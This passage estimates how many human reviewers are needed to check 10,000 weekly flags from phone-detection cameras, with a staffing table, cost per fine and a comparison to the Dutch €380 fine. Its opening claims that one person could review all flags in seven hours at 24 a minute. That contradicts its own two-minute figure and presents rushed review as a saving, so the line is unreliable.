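If a camera system produces 10,000 flags a week and a reviewer spends two minutes on each, the review takes about 333 hours, which is the work of roughly nine full-time reviewers at 37 hours a week. At 24 flags a minute, one person could review them all in about seven hours, so an agency can save a lot of money by rushing the review.

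The next table adds the other checks, assuming that reviewers accept 9,000 flags, a second person checks all of these, and 6% of the fines lead to an objection.

| Task | Cases | Minutes each | Hours | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check | 10,000 | 2 | 333 | 9.0 |
| Planted test cases | 200 | 2 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Second check of accepted flags | 9,000 | 2 | 300 | 8.1 |
| Audit of 400 accepted and 100 rejected flags | 500 | 10 | 83 | 2.3 |
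| Review on request | 540 | 30 | 270 | 7.3 |
| Total | | | 993 | 26.8 |

If holidays, illness, training and breaks leave each reviewer 28 of 37 weekly hours for checking pictures, the first check alone needs 12 people and the whole programme about 36. At an assumed €40 an hour, the programme costs roughly €6 per fine, compared with the €380 fine for holding a phone at the wheel in the Netherlands. An agency that can pay for only nine reviewers could handle about 2,500 flags a week this way, so it would have to run fewer cameras or send only the clearest flags for review.
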